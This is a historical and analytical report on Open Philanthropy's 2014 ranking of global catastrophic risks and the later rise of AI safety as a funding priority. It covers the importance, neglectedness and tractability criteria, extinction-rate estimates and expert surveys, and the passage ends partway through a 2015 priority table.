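# Open Philanthropy's 2014 Comparison of Global Catastrophic Risks and Its Effect on AI Safety Funding and Careers

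## How GiveWell Labs set out to choose causes, 2011 to early 2014

A global catastrophic risk is one bad enough to worsen humanity's very long-term course, through anything from a sharp slowdown in progress to extinction. In June 2014, Alexander Berger of GiveWell Labs, a research project on large-scale giving, compared about ten such risks in the blog post *Potential Global Catastrophic Risk Focus Areas* to work out which ones a big donor should address. He ranked biosecurity (protection against pandemics and biological weapons) first, research on geoengineering (deliberate cooling of the climate) and its governance second, and artificial intelligence third, and noted that colleagues disagreed about AI.

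### The funder and its money

GiveWell recommends charities to donors, mainly charities that work in poor countries. In 2011 it started GiveWell Labs to look for good uses of money beyond that kind of charity. The project became the Open Philanthropy Project in August 2014, later shortened its name to Open Philanthropy, and has been called Coefficient Giving since November 2025. This report calls it Open Philanthropy, the name it had for most of its history.

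Its main source of money was Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and the software company Asana. Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures and became independent in June 2017, according to its managing director in Oehlsen (2024), *Philanthropic Cause Prioritization*. Good Ventures paid for research as well as grants. In November 2013 it gave GiveWell $675,000, which GiveWell planned to spend on consultants for subjects ranging from malaria to geoengineering research.

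Tuna took an active part in the investigations, and GiveWell's staff saw Good Ventures as the first audience for their recommendations. When Berger wrote "we" in June 2014, he meant both organisations, as GiveWell explained at the top of the original post. A ranking of risks by this group could therefore lead quickly to funding.

### Why start with the cause

In a 2012 post that Open Philanthropy later republished, GiveWell co-founder Holden Karnofsky gave the reason for comparing causes. At most major foundations, he wrote, the founder or president seemed to pick broad areas first, such as education or the environment. The staff then talked to people in the field, wrote a strategy, chose grantees and monitored them. Karnofsky had few complaints about the strategy and the grantmaking, but he objected that foundations chose their areas almost entirely "from the heart", with no systematic review.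 He guessed that this choice accounted for most of the difference in how much good philanthropists do.

Karnofsky presented it as a working hypothesis that the choice of causes is the most important decision a philanthropist makes. His one illustration was a conversation with Paul Brest of the Hewlett Foundation, a funder of GiveWell. He gave no measurements of how much results vary between causes, or between grantees within the same cause. *Strategic Cause Selection*, Coefficient Giving's current account of the method, still makes the same claim.

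Karnofsky also made a first list of criteria for a good cause. There should be a large gap between the world as it is and a better one that somebody can describe. The people who would benefit should lack other ways to get what they need, such as paying a business for it or putting pressure on a government. Few other strong philanthropists should be working on the problem, and those few should be getting good results. The last two conditions are hard to meet together, because a field with almost no funders has almost no results to inspect.

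### From a wide list to a commitment

GiveWell had started by looking for the best charities, and GiveWell Labs had at first looked for the best projects. In 2013, Karnofsky's *Refining the Goals of GiveWell Labs* shifted the focus to causes, meaning sets of related problems whose people and organisations an evaluator has to understand together. The change came partly from an attempt to assess the Cochrane Collaboration, a network that reviews medical research. GiveWell's staff already knew its work well, but they found they could not judge its situation without first surveying who else funded that kind of work. Karnofsky had also come to think that a funder may have to commit to a field before good projects appear there, so a lack of projects ready for funding did not show that a field had no use for money.

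GiveWell Labs began with a wide list of causes. Each promising one got a shallow investigation, planned to take about 20 hours, in which the investigator (at that stage Berger) asked what the problem was, what a funder could do about it, and which other people and organisations were already working on it. Karnofsky hoped to finish about one report a month. A smaller number of causes would then get a deeper study of about three months, done by an outside contractor where GiveWell could find one. The process would end with a recommendation that a major philanthropist enter the field and consider hiring specialists to explore it. Karnofsky thought a commitment of several years might be necessary, because forming relationships, finding grants and learning from the ones that fail takes time.

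GiveWell's (2014) investigation of global catastrophic risks as a general field, published that February, shows the kind of answers the three questions could yield. On the problem, the staff had no credible estimates of how likely the risks were, though some seemed non-trivial. On interventions, they did not know whether it was better for a donor to fund work on single risks or on the whole category. On who else was working on it, they found a few small organisations with combined budgets of a few million dollars a year. The last answer is much the firmest, as one would expect from about 20 hours of work, which is enough time to add up budgets but hardly enough to settle the probability of a catastrophe.

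Karnofsky admitted that GiveWell had chosen its first subjects partly by how well prepared the staff felt to study them, and that its early recommendations might be somewhat arbitrary as a result. Climate change, one of the first subjects, took far longer than 20 hours because its literature was so large. New, technical subjects with few written sources were less likely to get early attention, whatever their merits.

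By March 2014 the staff had completed 19 shallow investigations and two of medium depth, and GiveWell (2014) announced a plan to start choosing causes. The staff felt they were now familiar with two categories, global catastrophic risks and US policy, and left scientific research and foreign aid for 2015. Their top goal for 2014 was to make substantial commitments to causes in the first two categories, which GiveWell called a stretch goal with a substantial probability of failure. Committing to a cause would probably mean having at least one staff member spend much of their time on it, planning to continue for several years, and being ready to give $5 million to $30 million a year. The staff expected to take on no more than one to three causes in each category.

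Even the bottom of that range was comparable to the combined spending at the time of the small organisations working on catastrophic risk in general. Open Philanthropy was deciding which fields to enter, and it would be one of the largest private funders in those it chose, and in some cases nearly the only one.

### The three criteria

The staff compared causes using three criteria. Importance is how much is at stake, counting both likelihood and severity. Crowdedness is how much money and attention a problem already receives; most later writers use its opposite, neglectedness. Tractability is how much progress more money or work could make. Karnofsky gave the fullest early account of these criteria in *Narrowing down U.S. Policy Areas* in May 2014, and Berger reused much of its language a month later.

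Karnofsky acknowledged that these criteria were imprecise. The staff thought they could sort policy areas into enormously important, reasonably important and relatively unimportant, but only with limited confidence. On tractability, they could identify causes with a window of opportunity and crowded causes stuck in stalemate, but could make few distinctions among the causes in between. Crowdedness was easier to research, but there were several kinds of it, since academics may write a great deal about a subject that no think tank works on. The criteria also overlapped. Estimating the value of a victory requires some idea of which victories are possible, and a gap in existing efforts is a reason to expect progress.

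Karnofsky decided to look for causes that clearly stood out on one criterion and did relatively well on the other two. The staff were also willing to change the criteria if a cause struck them as promising for reasons the criteria did not capture. This is sensible when criteria are new, but it meant the criteria could not serve as an independent check on the staff's judgement.

### A formula, added later

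The criteria acquired a mathematical form only after Berger's post. Cotton-Barratt (2014), in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, a paper from the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute dated 4 December, gave "tractability" a mathematical meaning. 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on careers, built its own method on that work. The EA Forum's *ITN framework*, an entry on the discussion site of the effective altruism movement (people who try to work out how to do the most good), sets out the three terms, which multiply as follows:

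good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

The first bracket is importance, the second tractability and the third neglectedness. "% of problem solved" is the denominator of the first bracket and the numerator of the second, so it cancels. "% increase in resources" cancels in the same way between the second and the third. This leaves good done per extra dollar, which is what a donor wants to know.

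Suppose, to use invented figures, that solving a whole problem would do a million units of good, so each percentage point solved is worth 10,000. Suppose also that doubling spending would solve 10% of the problem, or 0.1% for each 1% increase in spending. If the field now spends $10 million a year, one more dollar raises spending by 0.00001% and does 10,000 × 0.1 × 0.00001 = 0.01 units of good. If the field already spends $1 billion a year and nothing else changes, an extra dollar does a hundredth as much good.

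80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* turns each term into a score on a logarithmic scale, where two extra points mean ten times the value, so readers can add the scores. The differences between problems can be very large. By its figures, the world spends about $300 billion a year on global health and less than $100 million on tackling factory farming. 80,000 Hours also warns that narrowly defined problems tend to score higher than broad ones. "Malaria" will score higher than "global health", so anyone who wants a problem to look more pressing can define it more narrowly.

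In the 2014 post, Berger discussed the three criteria in prose, added rough figures for spending and probability where there were any, and ranked the risks by judgement. Berger did not use a formula or scores, and the method of ranking by calculation came later.

### Can a cause be too neglected?

The formula is arithmetically true of any problem because its middle terms cancel. It favours neglected problems only if doubling the resources solves about as large a share of the problem in a neglected field as in a crowded one. This means that returns diminish logarithmically, with each doubling producing the same progress as the one before. The usual defence is that people take the best opportunities first. For example, mass immunisation of children works extremely well, but governments and large foundations already pursue it vigorously, so a new donor is less likely to find a top opportunity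 there.

The assumption is open to doubt in fields where very few people work. saulius (2020), in *A cause can be too neglected*, had looked into the welfare of baitfish and of rodents fed to pet snakes, which seemingly no one was working on. saulius first saw this neglect as an advantage but later saw a drawback too. The first people in such a field have no earlier work to build on, and they probably have to start a new organisation in which every employee is a beginner. Early money goes on set-up costs, so later money may do more good. If so, returns rise for a while before they fall, and low spending is a reason for caution as well as a reason to enter the field. finm (2022), in *Concave and convex altruism*, makes the wider point that some of effective altruism's simpler rules no longer hold when returns increase.

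80,000 Hours replies that diminishing returns are the norm for whole problem areas. It says returns might increase at very small scales, but is unsure even of that, because the first people to work on a problem also learn whether it is worth working on, which is valuable in itself. A different answer, from the comments on *A cause can be too neglected*, is that the formula should account for how much the donor plans to spend. Set-up costs may use up a small sum, while a large one can cover them and reach the better returns that follow.

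The second answer seems better for Open Philanthropy. A funder willing to put in a staff member, several years and at least $5 million a year has the resources to build a field's first organisations, and Karnofsky had already argued that a funder may have to commit before there are projects to fund. This does not fully solve the problem, though. Money can quickly pay for offices and salaries, but beginners still need time to become experts. A field may also be empty because able people looked at it and saw nothing useful to do. 80,000 Hours itself says that neglect is a good sign only when others neglect the problem for bad reasons.

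Ten years after Berger's post, Oehlsen wrote in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* that Open Philanthropy's staff used the criteria as proxies for cost-effectiveness when a direct estimate would be too difficult or too prone to error. Her example is lead poisoning, which the 2019 Global Burden of Disease study estimated caused about 900,000 deaths a year. Relevant spending was roughly $10 million to $15 million a year, and inexpensive measures had already reduced contamination in Bangladesh, where traders had been brightening turmeric with lead chromate. Oehlsen writes that tractability is typically the hardest criterion to assess because many causes fall into a vague middle range.

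Her paper covers the global health and wellbeing portfolio and explicitly excludes catastrophic risks. Lead kills people every year, so an analyst can divide spending by the harm done and compare the result with the figure for malaria. No such count exists for an engineered pandemic or for AI more capable than its makers. The criteria apply to those risks too, but analysts have to use judgement where they have data for lead.

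### Karnofsky's list of May 2013

A week before the 2013 method post, Karnofsky (2013), in *Possible Global Catastrophic Risks*, had listed the dangers that seemed most worrying. The post was partly a catalogue of candidates for funding and partly a test of a broader belief, that economic and technological development does much more good than harm. The full text, which Open Philanthropy later republished, has seven entries:

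- more powerful technology, especially nuclear weapons, biological weapons and artificial intelligence, which could make wars, terrorist acts and accidents more dangerous
- a natural pandemic
- climate change
- a slowdown in innovation
- a shortage of some key resource
- an asteroid, supervolcano or solar flare
- an oppressive government with power over a substantial part of the world

Karnofsky thought the odds were "quite low" that any of these would wipe out humanity in the next hundred years or so. To do so, weapons would have to be far more destructive than any that existed. Superpowers would be unlikely to use them, and rogue states or individuals had little record of obtaining the most powerful weapons. A pandemic would need a historically unusual combination of deadliness and ease of spread. In either case, some people would probably survive in government refuges or remote places.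 The staff knew of no particularly likely way that climate change, or the natural disasters GiveWell had looked into, would lead to extinction.

Low odds of extinction did not rule out global catastrophic risks as a cause, since a long halt in progress also counts as a global catastrophe. But the low odds left AI in a modest position. AI had no entry of its own, and the arguments against extinction by advanced technology were all about the people who might use a weapon.

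## June 2014: how the post compared the risks

By June 2014, a year after Karnofsky's list, GiveWell had published shallow investigations of seven risks: climate change, asteroids, large volcanic eruptions, nuclear weapons, antibiotic resistance, biosecurity and geomagnetic storms (disturbances of the Earth's magnetic field, caused by solar eruptions, that can damage power grids). Its staff had also studied geoengineering research in more depth. Berger used this work to judge catastrophic risks as a class and then to sort them.

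As a category, global catastrophic risks did well on importance and crowdedness but badly on tractability. A global catastrophe would be devastating by definition, but most natural ones are so unlikely that Berger put the expected deaths from them at perhaps hundreds or thousands a year. The case for the category's importance therefore rested on the arguments that new technologies might be much more likely to cause a disaster, and that even a very unlikely disaster matters a great deal to anyone who gives weight to future generations.

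He had several reasons to expect that few others would be working on these risks. Insurers and rich governments, which normally guard against risks, seemed to pay little attention to dangers that people think very unlikely. Most of the benefit of preventing a catastrophe goes to people not yet born, who cannot vote, and the rest is spread across so many people that no group has much reason to campaign for it. A foundation can give more weight to the long term.

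Tractability was the weak point because humanity has little experience of such events and may have to get its response right the first time. A donor would also struggle to tell whether the grants were helping, since a catastrophe is unlikely in any given year with or without them. Berger tentatively concluded, without giving figures, that the two strengths outweighed this weakness.

### Natural and human-made risks

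He then argued that natural risks were smaller than those people create. *Homo sapiens* is several hundred thousand years old. If humans had faced a 10% chance of extinction in every 10,000 years, their chance of surviving 30 such periods (300,000 years) would have been 0.9^30, or about 4%. Since humans are still here, the natural risk was probably lower than 10% per 10,000 years, which is itself only about 0.1% per century.

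Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall later made the same argument more carefully in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (2019). They assumed a constant yearly risk μ, so that the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt), and began with a cautious survival time of 200,000 years. At a yearly risk of 1 in 14,000, the chance of surviving that long is about one in a million, so the true risk is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000, the chance is about 10%, so the true risk is probably lower than that. Berger's example works out at a yearly risk of roughly 1 in 95,000, which gives a 4% chance of surviving 300,000 years but a 12% chance of surviving 200,000. The shorter period therefore provides weaker evidence, but it still supports the conclusion that natural extinction is very unlikely in any one century.

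Berger warned that anthropic bias could make this kind of reasoning suspect. Only species that have survived can study their past, so they will find a record of survival however dangerous that past was. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how much this matters by modelling the time a species needs before it can study its own history. In their simplest model, where a species gains that ability by chance at a constant rate, the bias raises their limits by less than a factor of two. If extinction risks were high, the few species that gained the ability would mostly have done so early and would have short records of survival, so a long record is still evidence against high risk.

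The reasoning fails if scientific observers always need close to 200,000 years to appear. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues thought this implausible, partly because the timing of modern behaviour varied widely. Art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, but became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago.

Chris Corliss, a reader, raised a different objection in a July 2014 comment on the post, arguing that by the same logic, humanity's long survival should rule out a high risk of self-extermination. Berger replied that the technologies in question are several orders of magnitude younger than the species. If nuclear weapons had carried a 10% risk of extinction every decade since 1945, humanity would still have had about a 48% chance of reaching 2014 (0.9^7). Surviving those seven decades therefore does little to rule out even a risk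 that high.

This answers Corliss by removing a reason for reassurance, but it does not show that human-made risks are large. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues admit that the evidence on human-made risks is far more speculative. In their main example, they take President Kennedy's estimate that the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis were between one in three and even, and assume that 0.1% of nuclear wars would end in extinction. The risk for that year would then be more than four times their most cautious limit.

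The survival argument has two other gaps. It concerns extinction, while GiveWell's definition of a global catastrophe also included the collapse of industrial civilisation, which prehistoric people did not have. It also covers only risks that have stayed constant or fallen. Berger noted that modern interconnectedness could make some natural risks unprecedented. Disease is the obvious example, since travel can now spread a local outbreak around the world. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculated that for natural disease to pose a yearly extinction risk above 1 in 1,000, modern conditions must have multiplied the old risk by between 14 and 870.

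The post's best figures were for asteroids. An impact big enough for a "possible global catastrophe" happens about once every 700,000 years, or 1 in 7,000 per century. NASA had already tracked 93% of the asteroids of that size and found none on course to hit the Earth in the next few centuries. The untracked 7% left a risk of about 1 in 100,000 per century. Berger thought the risk from comets might be about the same, although comets are much harder to detect. Asteroids were more tractable than most risks but also more crowded, because NASA and the B612 Foundation were already working on them.

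Estimates of how often large volcanic eruptions occur differed by several orders of magnitude, but Berger thought that eruptions large enough to cause major crop failures came no more than once in 10,000 years, a chance of up to 1% per century. That is close to the figure he later guessed for his three leading risks. He rated volcanoes lower mainly on tractability, because nobody can prevent an eruption and scientists have only a limited ability to predict one.

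He had two conflicting accounts of the risk from geomagnetic storms. A consultant who had contributed to many of the published reports thought a once-in-200-years storm could black out the world for years. In a model of a storm about that rare, roughly 10% of Americans lost power for between two weeks and two years.

Berger set antibiotic resistance aside because losing antibiotics would be a serious health problem but probably not a threat to civilisation. People lived without them until about 1940 and made most of their gains against infectious disease before then. He also expected others to take up the work as the problem grew.

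### Who was already paying

Berger next assessed how crowded each field was, mainly by how much philanthropic money it received. His impression was that American foundations and donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars a year on climate change and tens of millions on nuclear security. He knew of no other catastrophic risk that received more than single-digit millions.

Crowdedness kept nuclear weapons off the list. Berger claimed that the leading contenders had more potential for extreme harm than the other risks, but he named nuclear weapons as the one exception. The staff had also often chosen what to investigate because they suspected that other philanthropists were neglecting it, so it is not surprising that the risks they knew best had few donors.

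Three candidates remained: biosecurity, geoengineering research and governance, and (pending more investigation) artificial intelligence. Berger thought that, in general, they shared three features:

- more potential for harm extreme enough to change civilisation's long-term course than the other risks, nuclear weapons excepted
- a chance of such harm in the next 50 to 100 years that was very hard to quantify but might be 1% or more
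- very little philanthropic attention

The 1% figure was a guess with no calculation behind it. It also covered a broader outcome than extinction, so it cannot be compared directly with the limits from the survival record.

### The cases for biosecurity and geoengineering

Biosecurity came first because one programme could work on both present and future risks. Berger thought natural pandemics, especially influenza, were probably the greatest current threat, and that new biotechnology might create greater risks in the medium or long term. The US government spent about $5 billion on the field in 2012, but the Skoll Global Threats Fund was the only American foundation he knew to be active in it, at a fairly low level. Many of the people the staff had spoken to thought the country was poorly prepared and that a new funder would have plenty to do, but exactly what to fund was still an open question.

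The second choice was mostly about solar geoengineering, which means reflecting some sunlight away from the Earth to cool it. Berger thought it was important for two reasons. If climate change turned out much worse than expected, solar geoengineering might be a cheap and fast response, so knowing whether it works would be valuable. It might also be cheap enough for a small country to attempt alone, and countries could want very different things from it, which might lead to conflict. A rough survey had found only about $10 million a year for research on the science and governance, mostly from governments. Bill Gates personally funded some of it, but Berger knew of no foundation that had made a commitment.

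Some people objected that geoengineering research would weaken the will to cut emissions, which everyone agreed was the much better policy. Berger took the worry seriously but thought this effect relatively unlikely. He wanted better information and better rules, and accepted that these might make the use of geoengineering more or less likely.

### Does the order hold up?

Readers can check his order with the formula that 80,000 Hours and others adopted after the post. An extra $1 million from a donor would add 0.02% to the $5 billion of US government money in biosecurity, but 10% to the $10 million in geoengineering. If the two problems were equally important and tractable, a dollar would therefore do 500 times as much good in geoengineering as in biosecurity.

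Biosecurity ranks first only if importance and tractability together favour it by more than 500 to one, for example if it is 100 times as important and more than five times as tractable. Berger gave no sign of seeing so large a difference. He thought both risks might have a 1% or higher chance of causing extreme harm, and he lacked a detailed idea of what to fund in either.

One possible answer is to count only the government money that goes to measures that would help in the very worst pandemics. If that is a fiftieth of the $5 billion, or $100 million, the gap falls from a factor of 500 to a factor of ten. Another is Berger's own argument that private and public money are not interchangeable. Governments and foundations have different incentives and constraints, and a foundation might influence how a government spends a much larger sum. Open Philanthropy (2015) repeated this argument in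 an update the following March, and added that so much public money made the field more complicated for a funder.

Influence alone would have to be very strong to close the gap. For $1 million to have the same effect in biosecurity as in geoengineering, it would have to match $500 million of ordinary biosecurity spending, perhaps by making the whole federal biosecurity budget 10% more effective. If only $100 million of that budget is relevant, the same grant would have to match $10 million, which is much easier to believe. Together, the two answers make a reasonable case for Berger's order, but neither is enough without further assumptions, and he did not put numbers on them.

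These sums also depend on how broadly one defines a field, which was another of Corliss's complaints. He wrote that anyone who divides climate change, or any other issue, finely enough will always find a part with no funding, and that a donor to geoengineering would really be entering the crowded field of climate philanthropy. If climate philanthropy came to $300 million a year, an extra $1 million would raise it by a third of 1%, compared with 10% for geoengineering alone.

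Berger replied that none of the major climate philanthropies worked on geoengineering and that they seemed disinclined to start. He added that climate philanthropy, though fairly crowded, was still much smaller than global health. His first point is the better one, because part of a crowded field is still neglected if the field's other funders won't enter it, and in 2014 there was little sign that they would. But the prediction soon proved wrong when the Hewlett Foundation, a large climate funder, became one of the founding donors of a Harvard programme on solar geoengineering that Open Philanthropy (2017) also supported.

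### What later evidence did to the judgements

Geomagnetic storms received the most thorough follow-up. In late 2014 Open Philanthropy commissioned a deeper study from the consultant David Roodman. In *Geomagnetic Storms* (2015), Roodman first compared recent storms with the Carrington event of 1859, the most famous on record, and concluded that the 1859 storm was at most about twice as strong as storms that modern power grids had already survived.

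John Kappenman, the best-known source of the more alarming forecasts, had used a factor of ten. Roodman traced this partly to a Swedish engineer's estimate of the voltage in telegraph lines during a 1921 storm. The engineer had put it at about 10 volts per kilometre and explicitly ruled out 20, but the figure became 20 as it passed through an encyclopaedia and several papers.

Roodman then estimated how often such storms occur. Riley, an astronomer, had put the chance of another Carrington event at 12% per decade, which newspapers reported. Riley had assumed that storm sizes follow a power law, a distribution in which very large events are relatively common. In a second *Geomagnetic Storms* post (2015), Roodman fitted a more flexible curve to 373 storms since 1957 and got 0.33% per decade, with a 95% confidence interval of 0 to 4%. He admitted that this looked a bit low. A Carrington event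 had happened in the 200 years since the industrial revolution, but at that rate the chance of one in that period was only about 6.6%.

Two years later, Roodman's *Updating My Risk Estimate for the Geomagnetic "Big One"* (2017) corrected for the small number of large storms in the data. His estimate rose to 0.70% and the top of the interval to 11.6%, almost as high as Riley's figure. The new estimate still supports Berger's decision to leave storms off his list, but less firmly than the first did. Roodman also thought nobody knew how much damage a storm twice as strong as recent ones would do. Coefficient Giving's summary of the investigation, *Geomagnetic Storms*, still describes the threat as a possible opportunity for philanthropy.

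Berger had called a near-term pandemic a credible and likely threat, and had reported that preparations were poor. Covid-19, which spread around the world in 2020 and killed millions of people, bore out that part of the case for biosecurity. It is much weaker evidence about the chance of something bad enough to change civilisation's long-term course, since it did not come close to doing that. One event also cannot settle whether biosecurity deserved to rank above geoengineering.

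Berger passed over nuclear weapons because other donors already funded work on them, not because he thought the danger was small. That reason has weakened since the MacArthur Foundation, long one of the largest private funders of nuclear security, decided in 2021 to leave the field. A field's crowdedness can change within a few years, so a ranking that relies on it needs checking more often than one that relies on the size of the danger.

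Geoengineering dropped in priority fastest. In June 2014, Berger thought that many scientists wanted to do the research and that money was an obstacle. By March 2015, Open Philanthropy still considered the field promising but worried that a specialist might have to generate interest among people who were not looking for funding, and was unsure whether that would be wise. The field had been attractive partly because it lacked other funders, but the shortage of people to fund was now a problem, much as saulius later argued about very neglected causes. *Open Philanthropy Project Update* (Karnofsky, 2015) did not list geoengineering among the next steps that September, when the staff were turning to biosecurity and AI.

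The grants continued on a small scale. Open Philanthropy's *Solar Radiation Management Governance Initiative* describes a $500,000 grant to an organisation that brings scientists and officials from developing countries into discussions about the rules. The Harvard programme received $2.5 million over five years, and Open Philanthropy recorded an 80% chance that it would consider this grant a success within ten years. In September 2017 the governance initiative received another $2 million, according to Good Ventures' *Solar Radiation Management Governance Initiative* (2017). These sums were far below the $5 million to $30 million a year that GiveWell had planned to commit to a chosen cause.

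Other funders have since made the field much bigger. SRM360's *Who Funds Work on Solar Geoengineering?* (2026) counts $19.1 million for 2011 to 2015 and $214 million for 2021 to 2025. The earlier total is less than $4 million a year, well under Berger's rough estimate of $10 million, so the field may have had even less funding than he thought. Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Who Funds and Who Pays* (2026) also finds a steep rise, from under $6 million in 2020 to over $60 million in 2025. One company, Stardust Solutions, accounts for $75 million of SRM360's total. The Quadrature Climate Foundation has spent or committed $50 million, which is further evidence against Berger's view that climate philanthropies would stay away.

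Coefficient Giving ranks seventh among funders, with $16.7 million spent or committed, about 4% of the money SRM360 has found. It was an early funder, but the totals do not show whether its grants helped bring in the later, larger donors.

The worry that a small country might act alone now looks weaker. The Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) reports a Harvard researcher's finding that rogue players are unlikely to take control of the Earth's temperature. But ARIA, a British government research agency with a £56.8 million climate-cooling programme, wrote in *Who decides?* (2026) that there was still no agreement on who would decide whether to use the technology, or on what terms.

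## How AI moved from a disputed third place to a top priority, 2014 to 2016

Berger's third choice was AI, but he was not confident that it belonged above some of the risks he had left off his list, and the staff had not yet written up their investigation of it. He thought machines might outperform people at nearly all intellectual work within decades, though he doubted that anyone could forecast this with confidence. The dangers he listed included unemployment, accidents, crime and "extremely powerful autonomous agents", meaning AI systems that pursue goals on their own. He thought only these agents could conceivably cause a global catastrophe.

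Most academic AI researchers seemed not to see a substantial risk in such agents, and Berger was inclined to defer to them. He hesitated because he had not seen credible AI researchers back up this lack of concern with a rigorous public assessment. Some highly credentialed people were also taking an interest, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell thought there was already important work to do. Berger suggested that a donor could pay for such an assessment, which would be useful even if it showed that the majority were right. If Open Philanthropy did take up AI, he expected it to spend less there than on biosecurity or geoengineering.

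Karnofsky added a note to the post saying that he found AI considerably more promising than Berger did. He accepted that there were reasons, including expert opinion, to think little preparation was worth doing yet, but he thought the stakes justified work even with a relatively low probability of having any impact. He wanted to see well-funded, full-time efforts involving mainstream computer scientists, and he knew of none. He guessed that researchers were inactive because they had neglected something useful rather than because they had good grounds for confidence, and he hoped to make AI a priority if he was right.

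The two men agreed that the stakes could be very high, and both doubted that anyone could do much yet. They disagreed about what the experts' lack of concern meant, which a funder can investigate, and about how small a chance of success is worth funding, which is harder to settle with evidence. Karnofsky recalled in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* that in 2012 he had argued against supporters of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. Many of them held that MIRI's goal mattered so much that donors should put it ahead of every other charity, however tiny its chance of success. Karnofsky rejected that reasoning, so his "relatively low probability" had to be well above infinitesimal, but in 2014 he did not put a number on it.

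### What did AI researchers believe?

In the comments, Nick Beckstead, a former GiveWell employee then at the Future of Humanity Institute, challenged Berger's account of expert opinion. Researchers at the institute had surveyed the 100 most cited people in AI, and 29 had replied. The median estimates were a 5% chance of going from human-level AI to superintelligent AI within two years, and a 10% chance that superintelligent AI would lead to an existential catastrophe. Beckstead multiplied the two and got 0.5%, which he considered a substantial risk. He thought this was more likely to understate than overstate the risk that the respondents' answers implied.

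Multiplying the survey's medians of 5% for a rapid transition and 10% for catastrophe gives 0.5%, but this is not necessarily the median of the researchers' combined estimates. Suppose three researchers put the chance of a rapid transition at 0%, 5% and 50%, and the chance of catastrophe at 10%, 0% and 50%. The medians match the survey's, yet two of the three think the combination is impossible. If they instead answer 1%, 5% and 50% for the transition and 1%, 50% and 10% for catastrophe, the medians stay the same but the median of the combined estimates is 2.5%. The 10% also covered superintelligence however it arrived, and researchers may well have thought a sudden transition more dangerous than a slow one. Both figures were conditional on human-level AI being developed, so 0.5% is not the chance of a catastrophe by any particular date.

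Two low-sounding answers, multiplied together, can still imply a risk worth a funder's attention. If human-level AI had an even chance of arriving this century, a 0.5% risk given its arrival would be a 0.25% risk overall, or 250 times the asteroid risk in Berger's post.

Berger thought the disagreement was mostly about whether half a percent counts as "substantial". He found it plausible that most credible researchers would put the risk above 0.1%. But he did not trust a survey that 71 of 100 people had not answered, and he was unconvinced by the argument that their views were unrelated to whether they responded. The survey's organisers had anticipated this problem. In their invitation, reprinted in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), they told researchers that the results would reflect the field's views only if nearly everybody answered.

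This is a strong objection, because answers from the 71 non-respondents could have moved the median of the full hundred almost anywhere. Beckstead replied that a sizeable fraction of the field must still take the risk seriously, whatever the others thought. His conclusion does not quite follow from the medians either. If all 29 respondents answered both questions, at least 15 gave 5% or more for a rapid transition and at least 15 gave 10% or more for catastrophe, but the two groups could have only one member in common.

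Berger put more trust in a panel that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) had convened in 2008. Its chairs, Horvitz and Selman, reported in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009) that panellists were sceptical overall about an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design ever more intelligent computers, and about large-scale loss of control. Panellists suggested telling the public about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes". They also thought more research on verifying how complex systems behave would be valuable.

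The panel was not a representative sample either, and its chairs gave no probabilities. Beckstead pointed out that the organisers might have been less worried than their colleagues, and that panellists could have described a 0.5% risk as a "low likelihood". GiveWell's own interviews were not fully independent of the panel, because AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists Tom Mitchell and Tom Dietterich among the participants, and GiveWell interviewed both in early 2014, along with Russell.

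Berger also doubted the numbers themselves. He thought people are often unwilling to give odds of 1,000 to 1, even on things they consider very unlikely, so an answer of 0.5% may mean little more than "no". Neither the survey nor the panel could establish what the field believed, so he had good reason to want a proper assessment.

### The paused inquiry and the conference

In October 2014, Karnofsky (2014), in *Update on Open Philanthropy Project*, still named biosecurity and geoengineering as the top contenders and listed AI among several subjects under lighter investigation. By then Berger, who had ranked AI third, had moved to US policy, and Howie Lempel had taken over the work on catastrophic risks. Beckstead was due to join full-time in December. Karnofsky did not later give Berger's move as a reason for AI's rise.

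Karnofsky gave most weight to the reception of *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He thought its message was much like the one MIRI had been promoting with little success, and he expected AI researchers to ignore or pan the book. Instead, several public figures praised it, and Russell agreed that there was a "value alignment problem", the problem of giving AI systems objectives that match human values. The criticisms Karnofsky read did not persuade him, and friends in the field told him that many of Bostrom's points were new to their colleagues.

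In 2012, he had argued that advanced AI might work as a "tool" that supplies answers rather than an "agent" that acts, and he suspected that this was why experts were not worried. The reception also weakened that suspicion, because he saw no AI researcher use the argument against Bostrom.

The staff had paused their inquiry because the Future of Life Institute, a volunteer-run nonprofit, was planning a conference on the subject. Lempel and Jacob Steinhardt, a Stanford doctoral student who advised Open Philanthropy, attended the conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015. Many prominent researchers then signed an open letter calling for more research to make AI "robust and beneficial", and Elon Musk gave the institute $10 million to fund such research.

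In March, Open Philanthropy (2015) called the conference "a major update". The staff took the letter as fairly clear evidence that a wide variety of experts saw real risks and thought useful preparation was possible. But the letter was broad, and Karnofsky did not read it as a clear endorsement of Bostrom's arguments. He concluded, partly from reports of the conference, that the strong counterarguments he had expected from experts did not exist.

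Open Philanthropy's later shallow investigation of AI, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, made a more debatable argument. It treated the signatories' support for research on loss of control as a reason to take the problem more seriously, but added that if they had signed without thinking much about it, that was also concerning, because the people best placed to examine the risk might be failing to do so. Inattention among experts shows only that a subject is neglected and that their lack of concern is not reassuring, and it does not make a catastrophe more likely.

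### The ranking of March 2015

The staff published a spreadsheet of their priorities with the March update. They revised it later, so surviving copies may include changes made after March. These are some of the ratings:

| Cause | Priority | Risk level | Opportunities for a philanthropist | Need for a full-time specialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 1 | High | Relatively strong | Very high |
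| Artificial intelligence | 2 | High | Highly uncertain | Low |
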